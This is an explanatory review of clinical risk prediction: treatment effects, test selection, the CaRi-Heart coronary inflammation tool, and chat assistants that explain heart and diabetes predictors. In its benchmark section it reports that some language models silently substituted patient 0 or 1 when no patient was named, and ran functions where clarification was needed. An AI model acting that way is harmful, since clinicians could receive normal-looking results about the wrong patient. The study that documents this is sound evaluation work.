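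Researchers often try to inform a treatment decision with a model built only on patients who received the treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on a heart-lung machine. All 58 included only patients who had received the treatment, yet 11 stated that their main aim was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Such data don't show what would have happened to the same patients without the treatment, and adding more patients like these or using a more flexible model would not solve that problem.

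### Taking the effect from trials

The simplest remedy is to use the predictor only for the starting risk and take the effect of the change from elsewhere, ideally from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment:

risk with treatment = starting risk × relative risk

The preventive drug in the earlier example has a relative risk of 0.75, so it lowers the invented patient's risk from 32% to 24%. About 12 or 13 people like the patient would have to take the drug for ten years for one of them to avoid an event. The same drug lowers the risk for people like the reference person from 7.6% to 5.7%, so about 53 of them would have to take it for ten years for one to avoid an event.

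Lin, Poppe and colleagues (2024), in *Making predictions under interventions*, compared this remedy with two alternatives, using PREDICT data on 453,451 New Zealanders. One alternative was the ordinary what-if query. The other estimated the effect from the patients' own records, by giving people different weights so that those who made a change resembled those who didn't on every recorded confounder. The three methods gave these relative risks, where a number below 1 means a benefit:

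| Change | What-if query | Patients' records | Published research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Starting blood pressure drugs | 1.12 | 1.16 | 0.73 |
| Starting cholesterol drugs | 0.71 | 1.02 | 0.75 |

The methods roughly agree about smoking, although the what-if query gives the largest benefit. It lowers the median smoker's five-year risk from 3.9% to 2.5%, while applying the published effect lowers it to 2.8%. The query changes "current smoker" to "ex-smoker", which matches quitting better than "non-smoker" does. For blood pressure drugs, two of the methods show harm. The what-if query gives a relative risk of 1.12 even when it assumes that the drugs bring systolic pressure down to 130, and 1.41 if the user changes only the prescription.

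The estimates from patients' records were no better because the method can only balance recorded confounders. Lin and colleagues consider the apparent harm implausible and attribute it to remaining confounding. The estimates were also very uncertain. For stopping smoking, the 95% interval ran from 0.20 to 1.20, which includes both a very large benefit and some harm.

With the published relative risk for smoking, the invented patient's risk after quitting would be about 23%, still above the 20% threshold, rather than the 19% from the what-if query. The formula is made up, so the size of the gap means little, but a real patient could be falsely reassured in the same way.

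*Benefits and harms of antihypertensive treatment* (Wang, Koshiaris and colleagues, 2026) used the same multiplication for harms as well as benefits. It estimated each person's risk of cardiovascular events and of six possible harms from the records of about 5.6 million people in England, then applied relative effects from trials. Treating 1,000 people for ten years would prevent about 8 cardiovascular events (95% interval 1 to 14) and cause about 2 serious falls (95% interval 4 prevented to 10 caused). Treatment would cause more cases of low blood pressure needing hospital care, and of high potassium, than the number of cardiovascular events it prevented, though these two harms are usually less serious than a heart attack or stroke.

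For this multiplication, Wang and colleagues assume that the relative effect is the same for everyone, so older or frailer people benefit more only because their starting risk is higher. The trial result must also apply to the patients who use the tool, but *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* warns that treatments may work less well in routine care than in trials.

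The starting risk must also be the risk without the treatment. Suppose people like the invented patient would have a risk of 32% without a drug and 24% with it, but half of those in the training data started taking it early on. The model would estimate their risk at 28%. Multiplying that by 0.75 gives 21%, which counts part of the drug's benefit twice. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment* (Xu, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) dealt with this using the records of 1.68 million British patients. Its model included a 25% reduction in risk from the moment a patient started a statin, so it estimated the risk without one.

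### Models built for prediction under intervention

Some researchers build the effects of treatment into the predictor itself. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, compared several ways of doing this on the records of 4 million people in England. Their example is Jane, a 65-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes, a systolic pressure of 140 and a body mass index (BMI) of 30. She starts taking blood pressure tablets and returns three months later with a pressure of 120:

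| Model | Ten-year risk without tablets | Risk with tablets | Risk with tablets, at the second visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction model | 15.3% | 17.7% | – |
| Effect of tablets fixed at a published estimate | 17.3% | 12.8% | 11.1% |
| The same, using her pressure before treatment | 17.5% | 13.0% | 13.0% |

In the ordinary model, taking the tablets raises Jane's predicted risk. Fixing their effect corrects this but causes a different error at the second visit. Jane has done what the first prediction assumed, so her predicted risk should still be 12.8%. Instead it falls further, because the model counts both the tablets and the drop in blood pressure they caused. Entering her blood pressure from before treatment removes the double counting.

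This approach is unwieldy when a patient is considering several changes, and medical records seldom show who changed their diet. So Sperrin and colleagues also built a model that represents every change by its effect on blood pressure, cholesterol and BMI. Each additional unit of systolic pressure multiplies the hazard by 1.025, so a drop of 20 units divides it by about 1.64. In the version they found most accurate for this purpose, Jane's risk falls from 16.9% to 10.7% if tablets lower her pressure to 120. Statins would reduce it to 12.6%, and bringing all three factors to healthy levels would reduce it to 6.2%.

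A model of this kind can also include knock-on effects, which a simple what-if query leaves out. Losing 5 units of BMI through diet would also lower Jane's cholesterol and her blood pressure a little. The paper puts her risk after the diet at 15.2%, but its hazard ratios suggest that this figure reflects only the lower weight, and that including the knock-on effects would bring her risk down to about 12.8%.

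The added flexibility requires stronger assumptions. The researchers need a correct diagram of which factors affect which others. They also assume that lowering blood pressure by 10 units has the same effect on heart risk however the patient does it, apart from any separate effects they add to the model. Some of their published effects came from analyses that adjusted for different factors, which can bias the result, and the predictions don't reflect how uncertain the effects are. The University of Manchester's *CHARIOT* project, which ended in December 2024, aimed to add a tool based on this approach to the health records that patients can see.

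Testing such predictions is difficult because nobody can observe Jane both with and without the tablets. Sperrin and colleagues assumed in their main tests that the published effects were correct, so those tests could not detect errors in them. They also tried following people who stayed on one course of treatment and reweighting them to represent everyone. Too few people received most of the weight, and some estimated treatment effects were reversed, which suggests that confounding remained. Van Geloven and colleagues argue that the final test should be a randomised trial comparing patients in hospitals that use the model with patients in hospitals that don't.

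## Which test to do next

A contribution chart ranks results that the clinician already has, so it doesn't show which missing result would be most useful. An input can come last on the chart and still be the one most worth measuring.

Suppose the invented heart patient has never had a cholesterol test, and the software fills in the reference person's value of 5. Cholesterol then contributes nothing to the prediction. It also contributes nothing for a non-smoker who is otherwise the same. But the true value could be anywhere from 4 to 7:

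| Patient | Risk if cholesterol is 4 | Risk if it is 5 (assumed) | Risk if it is 7 | Can the result cross the 20% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker | 22% | 27% | 38% | No |
| Non-smoker | 12% | 15% | 23% | Yes |

The test could change the recommendation only for the non-smoker, but it could move the smoker's prediction further. Ranking tests by how far they might move the prediction would therefore also give the wrong answer.

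### From pretest probability to updated probability

Doctors have an older method for judging a test that needs only a few numbers. In an invented example, a patient with chest pain has a 30% chance of narrowed coronary arteries. This is the pretest probability, the probability of disease before the test result is known. The test has a sensitivity of 0.9, so 90% of people with the disease test positive, and a specificity of 0.8, so 80% of people without it test negative. The doctor would treat anyone whose probability of disease is above 15%.

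Each result has a likelihood ratio, which is how common that result is among people with the disease divided by how common it is among people without it:

- positive result: 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5
- negative result: 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125

Multiplying the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. A probability of 30% means odds of 0.43. A positive result raises the odds to 1.93, or a probability of 66%, and a negative result lowers them to 0.054, or 5%. Counting people gives the same answer for a positive result. Of 1,000 patients like this one, 300 have the disease, and 270 of them test positive. Of the 700 who don't have it, 140 also test positive. So 270 of the 410 patients who test positive have the disease, which is 66%.

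The doctor would treat after a positive result but not after a negative one, so the test can change the decision. If the pretest probability were 3%, a positive result would raise it only to 12%. The doctor would not treat after either result, so the test would be pointless for this decision.

With a threshold of 15%, this test can change the decision only if the pretest probability is between about 4% and 59%. Above 59%, even a negative result leaves the patient's probability above the threshold.

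This arithmetic relies on two assumptions that often fail. The first is that the test's sensitivity and specificity apply to this patient, although a test usually detects advanced disease more easily than early disease. The second is that when a doctor combines tests, their errors are independent. If the patient with a 30% probability tests positive twice, multiplying the odds by 4.5 each time gives a probability of 90%. But if whatever caused a false positive the first time would cause it again, the second result adds no information and the probability is still 66%.

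### Whether the test is worth its cost

A test that can change the decision may still do more harm than good. To compare the two, someone has to put benefits and harms on one scale. A treatment threshold of 15% already implies a ratio between them: treating a person who has the disease does 17 points of good for every 3 points of harm done by treating a person who doesn't. (At 15%, the expected good and harm are then equal, at 2.55 points each.) The value of a test is

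value = sum over results r of [ P(r) × benefit of the best action after r ] − benefit of the best action without the test − cost and harm of the test

For 1,000 patients with a pretest probability of 30%, treating everyone yields 300 × 17 − 700 × 3, or 3,000 points. Testing first and treating only those who test positive yields 270 × 17 − 140 × 3, or 4,170 points. Testing misses 30 people with the disease but avoids unnecessary treatment for 560 others. The gain is about 1.2 points per person, before subtracting anything for the test itself.

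| Pretest probability | After a positive result | After a negative result | Gain from the test, in points per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12% | 0.4% | 0 |
| 15% | 44% | 2% | 1.8 |
| 30% | 66% | 5% | 1.2 |
| 70% | 91% | 23% | 0 |

The gain is greatest at the threshold, where the doctor has least idea what to do.

The same calculation can compare tests. A scan with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.9 would gain 1.6 points at a pretest probability of 30%. If its radiation, delay and price subtract 0.8 points, its net gain is 0.8. If those of the less accurate test subtract only 0.2, that test has a net gain of 1.0 and is the better choice. Another patient might weigh the radiation or the wait differently.

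### Letting an algorithm choose

An algorithm can repeat this calculation for every missing input. It estimates how likely each possible result is, given what the clinician already knows about the patient. It works out the new prediction and the best action after each result, averages the benefits and subtracts the test's cost. The clinician does the test with the highest value and enters the result, and the algorithm starts again. It stops when no remaining test is worth its cost.

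Some versions simplify the calculation by choosing the test expected to reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis the most. This avoids putting a value on treatment, but it can recommend a test for someone like the smoker above, whose treatment would be the same whatever the result.

Considering only the next test can also go wrong. At a pretest probability of 3%, the chest pain test has no value because a positive result raises the probability only to 12%, which is below the threshold. But two positive results from tests with independent errors would raise it to 39%, well above the threshold. An algorithm that considers one test at a time would never order the first. Considering sequences of tests solves this, although the number of possible sequences grows very quickly.

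The harder problem is that hospital records contain only the results of tests that doctors decided to order, usually because they suspected something. An algorithm trained on these records may overestimate the chance of an abnormal result in patients whom no doctor would have tested. The problem is extreme in the Cleveland data, where every patient had already been selected for angiography.

### Tools for chest pain

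According to *Development and validation of a machine learned algorithm*, a clinician who sees a patient with chest pain must first decide whether coronary disease is likely enough to justify a test, and then usually chooses between two kinds. Anatomical tests, mainly CT angiography, show whether the arteries are narrowed. Functional tests, also called stress tests, show whether the heart gets enough blood when it works hard.

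In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and tests, recommends CT angiography first for anyone whose pain suggests angina, and for people with other chest pain whose resting electrocardiogram shows certain changes. If the CT scan is unclear, functional imaging is next and invasive angiography is third, according to NICE's *CaRi-Heart for predicting cardiac risk in adults with suspected coronary artery disease* (2026). The European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guidelines instead start from a pretest probability, which doctors estimate from age, sex, symptoms and the number of risk factors. The guidelines suggest putting off further tests at 5% or below, recommend CT above 5% and up to 50%, and recommend stress imaging between 15% and 85%.

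A rule of this kind depends on good estimates of the pretest probability, and older estimates were often too high. *How should CT coronary angiography be integrated into the management of patients* reports an average estimate of 53% in PROMISE, an American trial that randomly assigned 10,003 patients to CT angiography or functional testing. In a large British group who had CT scans, only about 19% had obstructive disease, meaning a narrowing severe enough to matter. The patients were different, so comparing the two figures does not directly test the estimates, but the gap is large enough to affect decisions. With the invented test, a negative result leaves a probability of 12% if the pretest probability was 53%, and 3% if it was 19%.

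Researchers used the PROMISE data to build a tool that identifies patients whose risk is so low that they would gain almost nothing from a scan. *Identification of patients with stable chest pain deriving minimal value* tested it on 1,764 patients from SCOT-HEART, a Scottish trial of CT angiography. The tool classed 30% of them as minimal-risk, although an established risk score had given this group an average pretest probability of 30%, which most doctors would consider high enough for a test. The new tool ranked patients better than the established score (C statistic 0.785 against 0.730), but it was poorly calibrated in Scotland until the researchers re-estimated its weights. Before then, it overestimated the chance that a patient was at minimal risk, so a clinic that relied on it might have sent home people who needed a scan.

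ASSIST helps with the other decision, whether to order CT angiography or a stress test. Its developers also used PROMISE, with 9,572 patients and 57 facts recorded before the trial assigned them a test. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* explains that, for each patient, they compared outcomes after CT and after functional testing among the most similar trial participants. They then trained a tree-based model to predict which kind of test would give a new patient a lower risk of death and heart problems. Because the trial assigned tests at random, the comparison comes close to a true prediction under intervention, which few of the tools in earlier sections can offer.

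In the trial populations, patients did better with the strategy that ASSIST recommended. *The power of data-driven ASSISTance in personalized testing for coronary artery disease* is a commentary on a later study by Oikonomou and colleagues, which tried to check this in ordinary care using the records of 134,216 patients in the Yale health system and 3,901 in the UK Biobank. At Yale, ASSIST would have favoured CT for 18% of patients, while doctors had ordered it for 3%. About 8.5% of the Yale patients died or had a heart attack over a median of 4.9 years.

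Records like these can't show whether following ASSIST saves lives, because of confounding by indication. A trial in which randomly chosen clinics get the tool would be much more convincing.

### CaRi-Heart

CaRi-Heart extracts more information from a scan the patient has already had, rather than suggesting another test. Caristo Diagnostics, a company that grew out of University of Oxford research, developed it. About 300,000 people in England have CT angiography each year, and around 80% of them have no significant narrowing on the scan, according to ICT&amp;health's *NHS to deploy AI for earlier detection of heart attack risk* (2026). Doctors usually reassure these patients and send them back to their family doctor, but some of them later have heart attacks.

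CaRi-Heart examines the fat around the three main coronary arteries. Inflammation in an artery changes how strongly the fat next to it absorbs X-rays. The software uses this to score each artery's inflammation as a percentile among people of the same age and sex. An algorithm then combines the scores with the plaque and narrowing visible on the scan and with risk factors such as smoking, diabetes and cholesterol. Trained staff at the company carry out the analysis, and the hospital gets a report within 48 hours.

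The final output is a probability of death, although headlines have described it as a prediction of heart attacks. The version NICE described in March 2026 gave the risk of dying from heart disease within eight years. The version American regulators authorised in July gives the ten-year risk of cardiovascular death, according to HCPLive's *CaRi-Heart Receives FDA De Novo Authorization for Coronary Inflammation* (2026). At a steady death rate, a risk of 10% over eight years becomes 12% over ten, so a patient's number could rise between versions even if the patient hasn't changed. Clinicians also can't compare the output with a ten-year QRISK3 score, because QRISK3 includes events that people survive. On the eight-year scale, 10% or more counts as very high risk and 5% to 10% as high.

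### How well it predicts

NICE's *Review decision* (2025) summarises a study of 3,393 British patients in which the risk classes predicted cardiac deaths and other major cardiac events, including among people without obstructive disease. Adding CaRi-Heart to QRISK3 and a standard grading of the CT scan ranked patients by risk more accurately. This comparison matters because an ordinary reading of the scan already helps predict events. Cademartiri (2026), in *Could One Coronary CT Provide 10 Years of Prognostic Information?*, cites a new analysis of SCOT-HEART to support assessing plaque as well as narrowing, and experts told NICE that doctors don't use this information consistently. In people with obstructive disease, however, CaRi-Heart appeared to overestimate the risk.

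The largest validation so far, published in *JAMA Cardiology* in November 2026, followed 19,110 patients for a median of 6.7 years (Faisal, 2026, *NHS Approves AI That Predicts Heart Attacks a Decade in Advance*). *Caristo's CaRi-Heart FAI-Score Demonstrates Superior Prognostic Capability in Landmark Study* (Caristo Diagnostics, 2026) describes it as a study of the inflammation score. It is evidence that the score helps predict later events, but the final ten-year percentage could still be poorly calibrated. Because the median follow-up was 6.7 years, fewer than half of the patients can have been observed for the full ten.

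### Observed effects and modelled benefits

Two studies have looked at what doctors do with the result. In the first, at four NHS trusts in 2021 and 2022, local teams recorded their treatment plans for 744 patients, then received the CaRi-Heart reports and changed the plan for 45% of the patients. They started a statin in 24%, raised the dose in 13%, and added another drug in 8%, mostly colchicine, an anti-inflammatory that the NHS does not recommend for this purpose. In a later NHS pilot with more than 1,600 patients, about half started a statin or had their dose raised after CaRi-Heart reclassified their risk, according to the NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI technology that predicts heart attack risk approved for NHS use*.

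CaRi-Heart passes the first test by the standard of the chest pain example, because its result often changes the action. The effect may be smaller now than in 2021, since NICE widened its advice on statins in December 2023 and many of these patients could get a statin without a CaRi-Heart report. Neither study shows how many patients avoided a heart attack, and NICE found "no direct evidence" on that in its 2025 review.

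The figures for lives saved come from a model, which predicts 12% fewer cardiac deaths, 11% fewer heart attacks, and 4% fewer strokes and cases of heart failure. The Oxford team combined the death and event rates of the 3,393 patients, the treatment changes in the 744, and the effect of statins in earlier trials, then projected the results over the patients' lifetimes. They assumed that everyone takes the prescribed drugs. They also assumed that statins work as well in people assigned to a risk group by CaRi-Heart as in people assigned to it by conventional risk factors, as in the trials. NICE considers this second assumption uncertain.

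Faisal reports that the tool could prevent about 7,740 cardiac deaths in England every year, a figure that has been widely repeated. Applying the modelled 129 fewer deaths per 5,000 patients to 300,000 annual scans gives the same number. If the figure was calculated this way, it counts deaths avoided over the whole lifetimes of the people scanned in one year and assumes that all of them get the analysis. Most of those deaths would have occurred far in the future.

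Direct evidence that a test improves outcomes is useful because a test can predict well and still fail to improve them, for instance because most of the people it identifies would have received treatment anyway. Coronary artery calcium, which doctors also measure by CT, is another well-known predictor of heart disease. Yet the European Society of Cardiology's *New data presented on the use of coronary artery calcium* (2026) reports that major cardiovascular events were no less common when doctors used it instead of traditional risk factors to decide who should start a statin.

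In 2023 NICE recommended CaRi-Heart only for research, but it changed its position on 2 December 2026. Faisal reports that NICE now recommends routine use for people with suspected coronary disease whose scan shows no obstruction, and use for three years, while researchers collect more evidence, for those with an obstruction. This difference fits the evidence, since the predictions were too high in people with obstructive disease and it is less clear what extra treatment they should get. Cost may also have contributed to the decision. At £700 a scan, the modelled cost of an additional year of life in good health was £3,244, and no more than £6,592 under less favourable assumptions, such as statins working half as well. Both figures are low by NHS standards, so the scan could still be worth its cost if the benefit were much smaller than predicted.

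### Inflammation as a reason

Besides a risk percentage, CaRi-Heart's report shows which arteries appear inflamed, how unusual that inflammation is for the patient's age and sex, and how much plaque there is. These details could explain a high risk in someone who seems healthy. *What CCTA-Based AI Detection of Coronary Inflammation May Reveal* (Hall, 2026) reports that among people with no diabetes, high blood pressure, smoking history or obesity, a high inflammation score was associated with a more than 12-fold higher risk of cardiovascular death.

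The outputs that NICE lists do not show how much each factor contributes to the final risk. A clinician can read that the right coronary artery is at the 95th percentile for inflammation and that the patient's risk is 9%, but can't tell whether the risk would be 8% or 3% with a typical inflammation score, because a percentile only shows how rare a value is. The score also doesn't show why the artery is inflamed.

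So far, the reason for a high result also has little effect on treatment. Most patients with a high result get a statin, as they would if plaque or cholesterol had put them in the same risk class. When NICE first assessed CaRi-Heart, its reviewers found no studies in which treatment depended on any measure of coronary inflammation. Until such studies exist, "your arteries are inflamed" is mainly a reason to take the predicted risk seriously.

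### Why explanation tools rarely suggest a test

None of the explanation methods described so far calculates the value of obtaining a missing result, and none of the nine categories in the XAI Question Bank covers what to measure next. ASSIST recommends a test but is not designed to explain a prediction.

A what-if query can help a clinician decide whether a test is worth doing. The clinician can enter a low and a high value for a missing cholesterol result and see whether the risk crosses the threshold, as in the example at the start of this section. To rank several tests, the tool would also need estimates of how likely each value is for this patient, how accurate each test is and what the clinician would do after each result. It would have to record which inputs were measured and which the software filled in. Someone would have to enter each test's drawbacks, including its price and the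 wait, and remove tests that the clinic can't do, such as an exercise test or a scan in most family doctors' surgeries.

Even then, the ranking could only include measurements that the model uses or that someone has linked to it. For instance, the kidney disease dashboard could not have suggested the eGFR test its users wanted to see.

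## Chat assistants that answer questions about a prediction

Explanations are usually shown in a dashboard with separate tabs for feature contributions, what-if sliders and the model's accuracy, and users must work out which tab answers their question. For example, a clinician who wants to try a low and a high value for a missing cholesterol result has to know that the software offers what-if queries and where to find them. With a conversational explanation tool, the user types the question instead, and a language model turns it into calls to the predictor and the explanation methods.

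*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known early assistant of this kind. Its language model translated each question into commands in a small programming language, such as "change this input" and "list the top factors". A program ran the commands and put the results into pre-written sentences. The commands could express 30 of the 31 questions the researchers took from the XAI Question Bank, but the best version translated only 77% of test questions about diabetes exactly right, and only 51% of those that combined commands in ways its training examples did not cover.

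Newer tools use general language models with function calling. The model receives a written description of each available function and returns the name of the function to run and its input values. It needs no special training for the task.

### From a typed question to an answer

Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, describe a tool of this kind for heart disease, the Explainability Assistant. Its predictor is a small decision tree fitted to the Cleveland data, so it estimates whether a patient has heart disease now. The tree classified 80% of 60 test patients correctly and missed a quarter of those with the disease. A question goes through five steps:

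1. The user types, for example, "What did the model predict for patient 42, and which features contributed most?"
2. The software sends the question to a language model, with part of the earlier conversation and descriptions of 20 functions.
3. The language model returns a list of function calls and a sentence about what it is going to do. Here the list has two calls, one for the prediction and one for the SHAP contributions, both for patient 42.
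4. The software runs those functions on its own server, using the decision tree and the patient's record.
5. It puts the results into fixed templates and shows them next to the sentence and the list of calls.

Other functions search for counterfactual explanations with DiCE, run what-if queries, look up a record, count the patients in a group, or list the cases the predictor got wrong.

The language model never receives the results. It therefore can't misquote a probability or invent a contribution, and the stored records stay out of the hands of the company that runs it. (This protection doesn't extend to what users type. A doctor who describes a patient in the question sends that description to the company.)

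The drawback is that the language model can't discuss the answer, because it receives only the earlier questions and function calls. If the screen shows that blood pressure contributed most and the user asks, "What if that were lower?", the language model can't tell what "that" refers to. It can't help with "Is that a lot?" for the same reason.

Fixed templates can also repeat mistakes in the material they display, such as the reversed chest-pain labels in the Cleveland documentation.

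A more basic problem is that even the right function may not answer the question. If the invented heart patient asks, "What would my risk be if I quit smoking?", the tool will probably run a what-if query and show the 19% risk of a non-smoker, not the 23% estimated for quitting. Someone using a dashboard has to change "smoker" to "non-smoker" themselves, and may notice what they are comparing. In a chat, the 19% appears directly below the question about quitting, so the user may take it as the answer. Slack and colleagues give an example with the same flaw, in which a user asks how decreasing glucose would change the likelihood of diabetes and gets the prediction for an edited input.

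TalkToModel also chose the explanation method for users, in a way they could not easily see. It ran SHAP and several versions of LIME, slightly changed the factors each method ranked highest, and kept the method whose factors moved the prediction most. This spares users a decision they are poorly placed to make, but it hides any disagreement between the methods. The test also favours methods that measure how much a small change in a factor would move the prediction, while the user may want to know which factors account for the high risk.

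### How often the language model picks the right function

Because the language model in the Explainability Assistant gets no results back, it can't use them to notice a mistake. Barbu and colleagues therefore tested six language models on 343 conversational turns. They wrote some examples by hand, had a stronger model produce more, and corrected those themselves. A turn counted as fully correct only if the language model chose the right functions with the right values, or called none when none was appropriate. These are the results for three of the six:

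| Type of turn | Number | Gemma 4 MoE | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 98 | 94% | 94% | 89% |
| Relies on a detail given earlier | 38 | 71% | 95% | 61% |
| Lacks a necessary detail | 34 | 91% | 82% | 50% |
| Conflicts with the conversation so far | 15 | 87% | 13% | 60% |
| Asks for something no function can do | 25 | 92% | 64% | 76% |
| All 343 turns, including other types | 343 | 90% | 87% | 79% |

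Gemma 4 MoE had the highest overall score. If each turn independently had a 90% chance of being right, a ten-turn conversation would have no errors only about a third of the time. Real conversations probably contain more direct questions than the benchmark, which would raise that to about half. Stronger language models, such as the two used to help build the benchmark, might also do better.

When the user didn't say which patient they meant, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes filled in patient 0 or patient 1 without alerting the user. This is worse than some other errors because the answer looks normal but is about someone else. The list of function calls shows the patient number, so a careful user could catch the mistake, but a busy one may read only the result.

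Several models also ran a function when they should have asked the user to clarify. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite handled only two of the 15 conflicting requests correctly. Gemma 4 MoE more often made the opposite mistake, failing to act on details the user had already given. The cautious model seems better for clinical use, since an unnecessary question takes a few seconds, while a result for the wrong patient could affect someone's care.

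Some models also mishandled questions about treatment, prognosis or referral, which no function covers. They treated these questions as requests for data and ran a series of explanation functions on the patient. A doctor who asks what to do and gets a chart of contributions to the prediction could easily take the largest bar as the thing to treat. Gemma 4 MoE consistently declined such questions and offered the available functions instead.

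*Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the same tool, reports a higher score. In its test on predictions of a building's energy use, the best language model got 94 of 100 requests exactly right. The paper contrasts this with TalkToModel's 77%, but the two systems answered different questions about different data. The heart benchmark is also a different test, because it includes 97 turns where the correct response is to run nothing.

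### Chat compared with a dashboard

Barbu and colleagues then compared the Explainability Assistant with a dashboard. Both used the same decision tree, SHAP, DiCE and what-if queries, so the comparison was of the interfaces, not the explanations. For practical reasons, the chat ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite instead of the highest-scoring model. Participants answered six questions with each interface, online and unsupervised. The researchers recruited ten people but excluded five whose answers showed signs of AI help or other misconduct. The remaining five were a radiotherapist, a final-year medical student and three students of public health or physiotherapy.

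All five participants found a patient's prediction and the effect of a single change with both interfaces. The clearest difference came when they were asked which factor contributed most to one patient's prediction. Using the chat, four of the five named resting blood pressure, the top factor for that patient. Using the dashboard, all five named "thal", the top factor for the model as a whole. Barbu and colleagues attribute this to the dashboard showing the two rankings side by side.

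That explanation is plausible, but one participant's answer casts some doubt on it. The participant wrote "thal = 3.0" and suggested leaving out the "average of population" as the starting point. A ranking for the whole model has no patient values or starting point, so this participant had probably found the patient's own chart. If so, "thal" may have been at the top of both the chart and the whole-model ranking. The chat and dashboard questions also concerned different patients.

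Even at face value, the result is weak evidence. On this question, four people did better with the chat and nobody did better with the dashboard. If the interface made no difference, four people whose results differed between the two would all do better with the same one by chance one time in eight.

When asked about the predictive model, one of the five participants named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model behind the chat. This person would probably judge the prediction by what they thought of Gemini, although Gemini had no part in calculating it. With only five participants, the true share of users who would make this mistake could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 70%. The mistake is still worth preventing, for instance by naming the predictive model next to every result.

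The participants rated the chat as easier to use, clearer and easier to understand than the other interface, typically by two points on a five-point scale. They did not rate it higher for trust or for how likely they were to use it again, and the person with the most clinical experience gave both interfaces the same ratings. All three people interviewed afterwards wanted the two interfaces combined.

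A participant who knew Estonian primary care made the more practical objection that general practitioners there don't have one of the predictor's inputs, the number of major vessels visible on fluoroscopy, a type of X-ray. The tool also shows cholesterol in mg/dL, while Estonian doctors use mmol/L. The units would be easy to change, but changing the interface wouldn't supply the missing vessel count.

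TalkToModel's user study provides stronger evidence that chat helps people find information. Slack and colleagues asked 45 health workers, nearly all without machine-learning experience, to answer questions about a diabetes predictor with the chat and with a dashboard:

| Measure | Chat | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 86% | 75% |
| Correct, of those answered | 92% | 66% |
| Correct, of all questions | 79% | 49% |
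| Median time per question, all participants | 76 seconds | 159 seconds |

Nearly half of the errors health workers made with the dashboard came from two questions about the top factors for a single patient. Questions of this kind also caused trouble in the Estonian study, so the difficulty is probably real even if the newer result is doubtful.

However, these tests may overstate how much chat helps. Participants had to answer questions such as "Is glucose more important than age for the model's predictions for data point 49?", which they could type straight into the chat, whereas a clinician with a vague feeling that a prediction looks wrong first has to work out what to ask. The tests also measured whether people could find facts about the model, not whether they made better decisions.

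In the energy study, all three specialists preferred the chat, but they had all used the dashboard first, so they had already practised on similar questions.

### Chatbots that recommend changes

The "Show Me How" chatbot gives its language model, GPT-4 Turbo, a much larger role. The model receives the patient's health data, calls the heart disease predictor and DiCE, and writes the recommendations itself. It then checks whether its suggestions are practical. If the user says that one isn't, it offers another.

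Bhattacharya and colleagues tested the chatbot with 34 lay people (average age 28) who played patients. Twenty-eight (82%) completed a task about why the risk was high, 32 (94%) completed one about how to lower it, and 30 (88%) completed one about the effect of a specific change. Each task took two or three minutes. They conclude that the chatbot improves recommendations, but they had no comparison group without it, so the study can't show whether the participants would have done as well with a list of DiCE's results.

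There is also some reason to doubt the predictor itself. It is 91.4% accurate, but a model that predicted no heart disease for everyone would be about as accurate, because only about 9% of people in the survey data report having it.

Thirteen of the 20 participants who had used chatbots before (65%) checked the recommendations against the accompanying charts, compared with four of the 14 novices (29%). A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The novices also scored lower on the tasks, yet the two groups trusted the chatbot about equally. One participant trusted it because "I did not notice anything that could lead me to mistrust it", but may not have looked for problems. These results could be a sign of over-reliance, although the study didn't test whether participants would follow wrong recommendations.

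Samimi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Visual-Conversational Interface for Evidence-Based Explanation of Diabetes Risk Prediction*, combined a chat with a dashboard, as the Estonian interviewees later suggested. Their software compares each question with a list of questions it can answer by calculation. If it finds a close enough match, a parser from TalkToModel selects the function to run. Otherwise the question goes to a general language model, Claude Haiku, together with the patient's data, the current chart and the last few exchanges. The software can therefore respond to nearly anything, but calculated answers and those written by the language model appear in the same chat.

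Thirty health professionals, mostly nurses, tried the chat assistant online. They asked for an explanation of the model's assessment in 30% of their questions, for recommendations in 23% and about particular factors in 21%. Twenty-nine of the 30 found that the chat helped them understand the explanations. But the researchers had excluded people who asked far fewer questions than the rest, so the results may leave out those who saw little use for a chat. Twenty-six found the recommendations too generic. One explained that a plan must account for the patient's psychological and economic barriers to change, none of which were in the data.

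The participants' trust also rose during the session, from 3.4 to 3.9 on a five-point scale. Seventeen said one display gave them confidence. For each factor, it showed the typical range among patients with the same prediction beside the range in the medical literature, and the two often overlapped. However, the researchers had tried several widths for the patient range and chose one partly because it matched the medical ranges well. The overlap is therefore poor evidence that the model had learned medically sound patterns, and it may have made people trust the model more than they should.

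### Calculated answers and freely written ones

Instead of using these tools, a patient could paste their results into a general chatbot and ask for a risk and the reasons behind it. The best evidence on how well chatbots do the calculation comes from a test called MedCalc-Bench. According to *Medmarks* (2026), it has 20 questions for each of 55 medical calculators, including the Framingham score. Each question requires calculating the result from a patient's notes.

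Language models are much better at medical calculations when software handles the arithmetic. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026), one language model wrote a program for each medical calculator, a second extracted the inputs from the notes, and the program did the calculation. This method got 87% of 1,100 questions right, compared with 63% when a language model did everything in one go.

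Most of the remaining errors probably came from extracting inputs from the notes. The second model extracted 97.5% of the inputs correctly, but the calculators need about six on average. If the errors are independent, all six will be right about 86% of the time, which is close to the final score.

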